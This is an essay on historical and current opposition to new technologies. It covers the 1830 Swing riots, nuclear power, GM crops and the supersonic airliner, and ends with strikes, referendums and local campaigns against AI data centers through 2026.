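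Even some farmers and magistrates helped the laborers. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that some farmers were putting their machines out in the open for the crowd to break. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, reminded them that the law protected machines as much as other property. A threshing machine often saved its owner little, because the parish had to support any men it put out of work, and farmers paid much of the parish's taxes. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued after the riots that laborers might as well do the threshing as do useless work on half-empty stomachs.

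Hobsbawm thought this revolt was probably the most effective case of machine-breaking, but that nobody could tell how much of its success was due to the laborers and how much to employers who had never been keen on the machines. In an earlier working paper version of their study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth claimed that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. It is best not to rely on this claim, because the published article leaves it out.

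### How the riots helped to reform Parliament

The riots also influenced national politics, though not in a way the rioters had asked for. In March 1831 the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to reform parliamentary elections. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a bigger majority, so he called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. His party, the Whigs, supported the bill, and nearly all the Tories opposed it.

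Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47-percentage-point rise in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their allies, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear association with the result, and nearby riots didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, held just before most of them happened. It therefore seems unlikely that the riots simply broke out in places that already favored reform.

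The reformers' share of English seats rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck's basic estimate is that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths (5.2 of the 13.7 points). Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

The bill could have failed at several stages besides the 1831 election. The House of Lords rejected it, and it became law in June 1832 only after there were more riots in the cities and the king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass it. The data can't show how much the farm laborers contributed to those later steps.

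The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population. It gave the vote to middle-class householders and seats to the growing industrial cities, but farm laborers got nothing. Aidt and Franck argue that voters and landowners who had seen the violence up close wanted to remove the danger of revolution, and that giving the vote to other property owners was a small concession that would do so. The riots frightened people with power into changing the law, but the laborers had no say in how it changed. Manufacturing towns, where the owners of textile machines lived, gained more from the Act than the villages where laborers had rioted.

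### Why rulers allow machines or block them

Economic historians agree that British governments usually protected new machines, but they differ over why. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Joel Mokyr describes how people whose skills or capital a new technique makes worthless use guilds, laws and violence to resist it. He thinks they failed in Britain largely because Parliament would not support them. Competition between European states also made resistance harder, since an inventor unwelcome in one country could take his idea to another.

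Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) gives more weight to rulers' fear of unrest. Frey argues that for most of history, rulers had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and much to lose if those workers rebelled. British governments began to support mechanization once merchants and manufacturers had political influence and the country's strength abroad depended on trade and industry. Frey thinks the Luddites had reason to resist, because wages lagged far behind output for decades and many displaced workers died before they could share in the benefits.

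Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson object to theories that rely only on economic losers. People who lose income but have no power can't block anything, they argue, while people with power could let the technology in and tax the proceeds. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) they conclude that rulers block a technology when it threatens their hold on power. In simplified form, a ruler blocks it if

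d × V > G

where G is what the ruler gains from the technology, V is the value of staying in power, and d is how much the technology lowers the chance of doing so. Suppose that V is 200 and G is 10. If factories would create an urban working class that makes the ruler 10 percentage points more likely to fall, the expected loss is 20 and he blocks them. If refusing factories would also make a foreign conquest 8 points more likely, d falls to 2 points, the expected loss is only 4, and he lets them in.

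Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why the emperors of Austria and Russia held back railroads and factories in the early nineteenth century. They also predict that rulers who are very secure or who face strong competition won't block technology.

The Swing riots fit Frey's account best. Magistrates who lived among the laborers and gained little from threshing machines were ready to give up the machines, while ministers in London were not. The three theories are hard to tell apart on the British evidence alone, since all three predict that a government at war or competing for trade will favor machines. They may also explain why the argument about a race with China is so useful to AI companies.

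### Workers who can stop the work

Some modern workers can resist machines more effectively by striking than by breaking them, because their employers lose money as soon as they walk out. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. After three days they accepted an offer of a 62% raise over six years and postponed the question of automation until January. In December, President-elect Donald Trump took their side, writing that the money saved by automation was nowhere near worth the harm to American workers.

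The final contract, which members ratified in February 2025, runs until September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated port equipment and lets employers bring in partly automated equipment only on terms that protect union jobs.

Trump supported the dockworkers although he has otherwise pushed for rapid AI development, which shows how much the circumstances of a dispute matter. A promise to protect dockworkers was popular and cost the federal government nothing. The shipping lines that would have paid were mostly foreign, and a new strike could have begun five days before his inauguration.

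In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach now have automated terminals. The union did not stop the machines, but the dockworkers employed at the time got a share of the savings, which few Luddites did.

Hollywood's unions used strikes to set conditions on AI. In 2023 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI-generated text as a writer's source material, a practice that would have let them pay less for a "rewrite". Studios also had to disclose any AI-generated text they gave writers, and could not force writers to use AI. The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them. The studios also agreed to notify the actors' union and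 bargain if they wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one.

Neither contract banned AI from film production or settled whether studios could train AI models on members' past work. But the idea of requiring consent spread. Video game performers struck from July 2024 until the following summer and won similar protection for their voices and movements. California passed a law in 2024 against vague contract clauses that would let a company replace performers with replicas. Union contracts expire, however, and both Hollywood unions had to bargain over AI again in 2026.

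Few people threatened by AI are in this position. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. A freelance translator can refuse a job, but the client can use a machine translation the same afternoon. Even strong unions could lose their leverage if AI became able to do all of their members' work.

### Where the resentment goes

Workers who can't strike can now vote. *Political Machinery* (2018), by Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, examined whether industrial robots had helped Trump win in 2016. They estimated each American area's exposure to robots from the industries it depended on and the number of robots those industries had installed. To reduce the risk that local conditions explained both the robots and the votes, they also used robot adoption in Europe to predict exposure in the United States. Trump did better in the more exposed areas, even after they allowed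 for trade and other explanations. They calculated that if exposure had not grown in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

A small effect could have changed the result, because Trump won those three states by a total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. Anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have done it, and robots were one of many such things.

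Studies of whole areas can also miss differences between neighbors, since a robot may replace one worker and make another's job safer. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021). A voter's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone a robot replaced in a car factory may now drive a taxi. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on the jobs similar people held then. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even when the researchers controlled for views on immigration and traditional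 values.

Those parties campaigned mainly on immigration and national identity, and Trump in 2016 talked far more about trade and immigrants than about robots. If automation helped them, voters who had lost out to machines were electing people who had no plan to restrict automation and so posed little threat to the robots' owners.

One possible reason is that workers don't realize what is threatening their jobs. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three survey experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*. She told some American workers about the effects of automation and compared their answers with those of workers she hadn't told. The information convinced people that automation threatens jobs, but it did not make them more favorable to welfare programs or retraining, or less hostile to trade and immigration.

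Zhang's result is compatible with the election studies, because reading about automation is much milder than losing a job to it. But it suggests that publicity about job losses may not be enough for campaigners. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that belief alone may not change what they want the government to do.

AI may also affect different voters than robots did. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while current AI systems do more of the work of programmers, writers and office staff. These workers are more likely to have degrees and to vote, so there is no good reason to assume that they would also turn to the radical right. They also have more savings and more choice of other work, and parishes where workers had these advantages saw less unrest in 1830.

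## Why did public opposition stop some technologies and not others?

Opponents of new technology in the late twentieth century had more ways to fight than the machine breakers did. They could vote, sue, lobby legislators and boycott products. Their results varied widely. People in both West Germany and France protested against nuclear power in the 1970s, but today Germany has no working reactors, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Europeans kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of nearly all their fields, while American farmers adopted them within a few years.

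The table compares five cases by the same questions.

| Case | Public opinion | Who could say no | What delay cost | Substitute | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Leaned in favor at first, hostile by 2011 | Courts, state governments, parliament | A great deal, mostly in interest and redesign | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
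| Nuclear power in France | In favor | Hardly anyone outside the national government | Less, because delays were short | Few, as France had little fuel of its own | Program went ahead |
| GM crops in Europe | Hostile | National governments, supermarkets | Lost sales for seed companies, little for shoppers | Ordinary crops | Hardly any grown since the 1990s |
| Supersonic airliner in the United States | Worried about noise | Either chamber of Congress | The program could not survive a year without funding | Ordinary jets | Canceled in 1971 |
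| New nuclear weapons in the United States | About 70% wanted a freeze | President, Congress | Possible weakness against the Soviet Union | Existing weapons | No binding freeze |

The nuclear freeze had the clearest majority behind it and never became law, so hostility can't be the whole explanation.

### Similar protests, different states

In the 1970s, the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany had similar aims, and each faced a similar alliance of electricity companies, reactor builders and officials. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt used these similarities to examine whether political institutions explain why the movements achieved different things. He classified each state by how easily new demands could enter its politics and how well its government could carry out its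 plans. The last column of the table gives the average delay by 1984 for nuclear plants due for completion between 1976 and 1980.

| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out its plans? | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 26 months |
| France | No | Yes | 16 months |
| United States | Yes | No | 86 months |
| West Germany | No | No | 56 months |

Political openness mainly influenced how people protested. Swedes and Americans worked through parties, hearings and lawsuits. The French had few of these options and turned to confrontation, and West Germans did both. The length of the delays depended more on the government's ability to carry out its plans. An American utility needed approval from several federal and state bodies, any of which could delay it, while in France the national government controlled both the licenses and the electricity company.

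Kitschelt considered a rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when their country has no strong oil companies to supply energy instead. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which retreated from nuclear power despite having weak energy industries.

Still, four countries are too few to rule out much. Felix Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. For each country, Kolb calculated the share of planned reactors that the industry failed to build or had to close. This is a better measure than the amount of nuclear power a country has. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from reactors and Canada 12%, but the Swiss movement had prevented a much larger share of planned reactors than the Canadian one.

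The size and strength of an anti-nuclear movement did not predict its success. France had one of the strongest and got almost nothing, while moderate movements in Denmark, Ireland and Norway won completely. Disagreement among politicians was the best predictor, followed by public opinion. Austria had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf when voters decided, by 50.5% to 49.5% in a 1978 referendum, not to let it open. Most leaders of the conservative opposition had publicly argued for a "no", and Kolb thinks the reactor's opponents would have lost without their support.

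Timing mattered too. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had not started building reactors when their anti-nuclear movements began, so their governments had little to lose by giving up nuclear power. Once a country had reactors, it had money and reputations to protect and seldom changed its policy. Opponents there could only obstruct construction, and Kolb found they did this better where institutions offered them more points of access.

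One weakness of Kolb's results is that voters and politicians often take their views from each other, so it is hard to tell which group influenced nuclear policy. His measure also seems to count every abandoned reactor as a success for the movement, even if a utility dropped it because of weak electricity demand. Kolb worked at a German foundation that supports protest movements, and his draft may overstate their influence.

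### Protest, cost and accidents

American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for decades. Orders had therefore stopped before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made the industry's decline worse but could not have started it. Demand for electricity had been growing much more slowly since the oil crisis of 1973, and interest rates were high.

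Delay is especially expensive for a nuclear plant because its owner spends billions before selling any electricity. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10% annual interest. It owes about $1.14 billion after a delay of 16 months, the French average, and about $1.98 billion after 86 months, the American average. A long enough court case could therefore stop a plant even if the opponents lost.

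When opponents of nuclear power sued in West Germany, judges had to consider their technical objections. A court had ruled in 1972 that safety took priority over promoting nuclear power, and a 1976 law required every precaution that science and technology allowed. In France, opponents could usually complain only that officials had broken a procedural rule, and courts dismissed most of their cases. Kolb found that German judges became more willing to stop construction once politicians disagreed about nuclear power. In a case about a planned reactor at Brokdorf, the court asked how it was supposed to know what the public interest was when politicians contradicted one another.

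Kitschelt knew of no case in which an American or West German appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear license. Kolb names only one German plant that litigation later closed for good, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before courts annulled its building permit. But fear of losing in court made officials examine every application more slowly, and new safety demands required more steel, concrete and engineering. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that delays from court orders and changed safety requirements had raised the cost of German nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour.

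Some writers conclude that nuclear power failed for economic reasons and that protest mattered little. Kolb replies that protest partly caused the economic problems. Both can be right, and it is hard to work out how much of the economic trouble came from protest. Building costs also rose in France, where protesters caused little disruption, but the increase was much smaller than in the United States. A recent American example also suggests that reactors can run late and over budget without much opposition. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia met little organized resistance, but they opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

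### Germany's exit and the revival elsewhere

West German protesters also built a political party, the Greens. It entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats, and the two parties decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010, a later coalition under Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' operating lives. The extension promised the owners about €73 billion in extra profit, according to Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), a set of short case studies of protest against technologies. In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

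Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives within days of the 2011 Fukushima accident, amid large protests. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had controlled for almost 60 years. Parliament voted that summer to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The French and British governments kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany differed because it had a large party ready to take votes from any government that kept the reactors open.

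The energy companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. By then the public had changed its mind. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called the closure wrong. The exit went ahead because it was already law, the owners had spent ten years preparing for it, and the Greens were back in government. This fits Downs's view that such measures tend to outlast the public anger that led to them.

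Elsewhere, governments have reversed similar decisions. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power gradually, but six of the country's reactors still run and its government now wants to build more. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, a reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from it for 20 years so that its owner could reopen it. Opponents of nuclear power had been able to rely on reactors losing money for 40 years, but the computing industry's demand for electricity could make them profitable.

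### GM crops and the supermarkets

In the mid-1980s, most Europeans had not heard of genetic modification, and their governments hardly regulated it. Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, reports that between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

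GM crops arrived in Europe in 1996. No GM food had hurt anyone, but in March that year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef infected with "mad cow disease", after long saying the beef was safe. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Neither event had a logical connection to GM corn, but newspapers began to cover it far more, and with more hostility. Environmental groups that had campaigned since the 1980s with little success were ready to use the attention.

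Several national governments, some of which included Green parties, banned GM crops in 1997 although the European Union had approved them. Campaigners also handed out leaflets at supermarkets. In March 1998, the British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products, and other big European supermarkets had done the same by the spring of 1999. Switching cost them little because ordinary corn and soybeans were easy to buy, and GM ingredients offered shoppers almost nothing beyond a slightly lower price. Supermarkets that kept GM ingredients risked losing customers to competitors.

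In June 1999, five EU governments said they would block any new approval of genetically modified (GM) crops. A crop needed broad support among the member states, so a minority could stop it for all of them. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004, a pause known as a de facto moratorium because no law required it. (Harrison dates it from 1999 to 2002.) In what Harrison calls "ratcheting up", companies facing different national bans then began to favor a single European rule, even a strict one.

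He thinks the supermarkets reinforced a trend that the national bans had started. Activists also destroyed test fields, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Vandalism probably explains only part of the fall, because seed companies had little reason to test crops they could neither plant nor sell.

American opponents had fewer places to apply pressure. Federal agencies treated most GM crops much like ordinary ones, and no state could hold up a national approval. By 2018, according to Harrison, Americans were growing GM crops on more than 70 million hectares and Europeans on at most about 0.1 million. But even in the United States, large buyers could stop a GM crop. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, gave up its modified potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other companies asked their suppliers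 to avoid it. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat that American farmers feared they could not export.

Europe's restraint on GM crops has lasted more than 25 years but was never complete. Its livestock farmers import millions of tons of GM soybeans a year as feed because they can't easily get enough protein elsewhere. The EU is also loosening its rules for gene editing, which alters a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM law covered edited crops, but in December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to treat plants with a limited number of edits much like conventional ones. The deal excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers, a trait that had helped make the first GM crops unpopular.

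### An airliner that needed a yearly vote

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to building an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Boeing won the contract, and the federal government paid most of the development cost. An aircraft flying at that speed makes a loud boom that people on the ground hear all along its path. In 1964 the government tested the public's reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise.

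A large majority could, so general hostility was weaker than it later was toward GM food in Europe. But the opponents were well organized. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups joined it. Economists of the left and right called the subsidy a waste, and scientists warned that the aircraft's exhaust might damage the ozone layer. President Richard Nixon, Boeing and the labor unions wanted to continue, arguing that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would otherwise take the market.

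In March 1971 both chambers of Congress refused further money for the airliner, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. An attempt to revive the program failed in May. The opponents had a great advantage because the program needed a new appropriation every year and both chambers had to pass it, so they only had to win in one. If Boeing had been able to pay for the aircraft itself, Congress would have had to pass a law to stop it, and a president who supported the project could have vetoed that law.

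The airliner was also easy to oppose because airlines doubted that it would make money, and ordinary jets already crossed the Atlantic in a few hours. Britain and France finished their version, Concorde, but only 14 ever carried passengers for airlines. The market that supporters had feared losing to foreign competitors turned out to be worth little. Since 1973, federal rules have banned civil supersonic flight over American land. In June 2025, President Trump ordered aviation regulators to lift that ban, after newer designs had promised quieter booms.

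### A majority for a nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About 70% of Americans agreed. As many as a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters in nine states approved freeze measures that year. The next spring, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

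The state measures were advisory, since states don't control nuclear weapons, and the House resolution had no legal force. The Senate rejected its own version. Congress could have refused to pay for new weapons, as it had refused to pay for the airliner, but the House voted money for the new MX missile only weeks after it passed the resolution. By voting for both, members could please supporters of the freeze as well as supporters of a strong military.

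In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. Many supporters of the freeze must have voted for Reagan, perhaps because they cared more about the economy or trusted him to negotiate. The freeze won when voters could decide on it separately but lost when it was bundled with a candidate, as Besley and Coate would expect.

The freeze movement may still have influenced Reagan. He first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told the protesters that he was on their side. *Efficacy of AI Activism* quotes him telling his secretary of state in 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, which went further than freezing them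 would have.

But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the movement existed, and the agreement came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. Some of Reagan's supporters credit his military buildup instead. The strongest argument for the movement's influence is that it made Reagan want to be seen negotiating while he was seeking re-election. It probably had less influence on what the negotiators achieved after that election.

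### How well do the cases fit AI?

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because it would harm others. By that definition, GM crops in Europe are a good precedent because seed companies gave up a valuable market, while the airliner is a poor one because its builders would probably have lost money.

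A collection of successes can't show what caused them, because failed campaigns may have had the same features. Kolb made this complaint about much of the research on protest. *Efficacy of AI Activism* tries to isolate the effect of protest with personal estimates, made after two to four hours of research on each case. They give the increase in the chance of an outcome, in percentage points:

- 30 to 50 points for the European moratorium on GM crops
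- 20 to 40 for Reagan's move toward arms control
- 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out
- 5 to 15 for the arms treaties.

Harrison at first measured the effect of protest by subtracting the chance of a ban without protest from 100%, until a reader pointed out his mistake. If protest raises the chance of a ban from 30% to 60%, its effect is 30 points even if the ban then happens, but his first method would have given 70. The corrected figures are still guesses by someone who has joined protests against AI, and the essay contains at least one other error. It lists Italy among the countries that never introduced nuclear power, although Italy had reactors until a 1987 referendum led to their closure. The ranking of the estimates seems reasonable, but the figures should not carry much weight.

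Some parts of AI resemble these cases more than others. Like a nuclear plant, a data center is expensive, stays in one place and usually needs local permission. Delay should hurt its owner at least as much, since AI chips go out of date within a few years. But the owner can often build in another county and serve the same customers. A new AI model is more like a new nuclear weapon in the 1980s, because no local council can refuse it a permit.

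AI also has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets. Harrison doubts that boycotts would stop AI's development because the companies are not relying on short-term profit, people use AI in too many products to avoid it, and many models are free. Pressure against particular uses of AI has worked better. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the US military analyze drone video, and the company let the contract lapse. But the military found other suppliers, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise it had made after the protest not to build AI for weapons.

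Harrison argues that users would lose little in a pause because they could keep the models they already have. That is a reasonable substitute for many users, but it is much less attractive to a government that thinks a rival country will continue developing AI. The most relevant precedent is Sweden, which had the ability to build a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s and gave up the program in 1968, partly because of public opposition. But Sweden's leaders had also concluded that a few bombs would deter nobody and might draw the country into a war, and American leaders have not reached a similar conclusion about AI.

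In 2023, Harrison thought the main obstacle to a pause was that no party in power supported one. He also thought AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, but that comparison is out of date now that AI companies are far richer. His first point holds up better, but it needs some revision because politicians of both parties now criticize the industry and some of its own leaders have called for a slowdown. If Kolb is right that splits among powerful people matter more than the size of the protests, these splits help AI's opponents more than another few points in the polls would.

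Limits on AI would be harder to enforce than limits on any other technology in the table, except perhaps the missiles. Inspectors can find a reactor or test a shipment of corn, but a trained model is a file that people can copy or use from another country. Harrison reports that downloads of VPNs, which can make users appear to be abroad, rose by 400% when Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in spring 2023.

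## What have local opposition and protest stopped in AI?

Data centers are easier to stop than AI models because each one needs land, electricity and usually water, and local or state officials control access to most of these. Residents have used this to stop dozens of projects since 2024, but the industry has kept building.

### How a data center gets approved

A developer usually looks for a site near strong power lines and then needs several kinds of approval.

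| What the developer needs | Who usually decides | What residents can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to use the land | City council or county board, on a planning commission's advice | Speak at hearings, sue, vote out members, get the zoning code changed |
| Electricity | The utility, and a state commission for prices and major power lines | Object before the commission, fight new lines or power plants |
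| Water | City utility or water district, sometimes a state agency | Press for a refusal or a limit |
| Tax relief | State, county or city | Demand a public vote on the tax break |

Residents have the most influence over land use. If a site is zoned for farming, an elected local board has to vote in public to rezone it. But where the zoning code already allows data centers, the developer can build "by right", without a board vote, unless the board changes the code first. Refusing a tax break makes a project less profitable but doesn't forbid it.

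Important decisions about a data center can come long before residents hear of it, as they did in Menomonie, a Wisconsin city of about 17,000 people. According to UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*, two city officials signed nondisclosure agreements with a developer called Balloonist in February 2024. Two months later, the council widened its definition of warehousing to include buildings that process digital data, which cleared the way for a data center. It isn't clear whether the council members knew about Balloonist's plan. Residents learned of it only in the summer of 2025, when the council was dealing with the land's annexation. After they protested, the mayor told Balloonist that the project didn't suit the city, and the council repealed the wider definition. Balloonist can apply again under the new rules.

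Residents have also removed officials who approved projects. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, replaced every council member who had supported a data center for Amazon.

### How many projects have residents stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for opposition to large data centers. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

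Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers about two years up to March 2025. Only $18 billion of that total was blocked, including a $14 billion project in Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew the Arizona project in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later, with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so it still counts the first as blocked. Residents near the first site succeeded, though their success may have had very little effect on the AI industry.

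Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* reports that at least $156 billion in projects was blocked or delayed in 2025, though it also gives the total as $152 billion. Lichtenberg's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) counts at least 48 projects for the year. The pace then rose, with at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives those figures for the following quarter.

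Two other counts leave out delays. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) is based on public records and financial information, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives more of Heatmap's results. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a narrower count by the research firm Relae.

| Count | Period | Projects | Value | Includes delays? |
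| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Yes |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Yes |
| Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Yes |
| Heatmap, in Random Lengths News | January–September 2026 | — | $260 billion | No |
| Heatmap, July–September only | July–September 2026 | — | $130 billion | No |
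| Relae, in McLaren | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | No |

Heatmap's figure for the summer is twice Relae's, so the dollar totals are rough. A few very large projects can account for much of the difference, since Relae's 16 averaged $4 billion each. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

The number of cancelled projects is probably a better guide, and it has increased. Relae found seven cancellations in the summer of 2025 and 16 a year later. Local governments refused seven of the 16 and ended another four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

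It is harder to show that opposition was the cause. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, because projects also depend on power, infrastructure and the market. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. A developer who can't get electricity might withdraw after an angry public hearing, and it would then look as if residents had stopped the project.

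Some retreats are easier to attribute to local opposition. In October 2026 Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that county officials had told the company to find another use for the land. Amazon disagreed about what it could legally build, but chose to avoid "costly litigation". Most of the 122-acre site will now become housing and mixed-use buildings.

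### What voters decided in November 2026

Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the first American referendum against data centers in April 2026, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city could create a special tax district worth $10 million or more, a common way to subsidize large developments. The measure restricted future projects, but the city already had a large one under way.

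On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to the legal publication National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists many of the results, and the table shows how much the measures differed.

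| Effect of the vote | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Bans all new data centers | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio; Alhambra, California; Edgewater, Florida |
| Bans data centers that use more than 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio |
| Requires a public vote on developments above $450 million | Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Keeps data centers off a piece of public land | Boulder City, Nevada |
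| Pauses approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days | Communities in several states |
| Advises officials without binding them | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey |

A limit of 25 megawatts allows an ordinary data center but excludes the giant campuses that AI companies want, such as the 720-megawatt one that developers started building in West Virginia in October. A 180-day pause only gives a town time to write rules, and officials can ignore an advisory vote. Mother Jones therefore overstates the results when it reports that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

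All 41 measures were local. Ohio has more than 200 data centers, and a ban in Urbana doesn't stop another from opening elsewhere in the state. Campaigners proposed a statewide 25-megawatt limit in Ohio, but it didn't qualify for the ballot. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause until November 2027, but according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the governor vetoed it.

Opponents won 40 of the 41 measures, but more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives in places where opponents had already organized, so the win rate is weak evidence of how other towns would vote. The margins are better evidence. The bans won 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and 77% in Edgewater and 82% in Alhambra, according to Truthout. In national polls, opposition is about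 as high among people who take a side, so these towns may not be unusual.

Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. No independent count supports that figure, but if it were accurate, it would suggest that money helps little once a question about data centers is on the ballot.

Councils and county boards have acted far more often than voters have. Truthout reported that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved a ban or moratorium before the November election. More local votes were due before the end of the year.

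### Has the country built fewer data centers?

The best evidence on total construction comes from satellite images, because companies announce far more data centers than they build. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counts a building as started when its foundation and steel go in. Developers started 11.7 gigawatts of capacity from April to June 2026 and 8.4 gigawatts from July to September, a fall of 28%. The number of buildings they started fell from 96 to 65.

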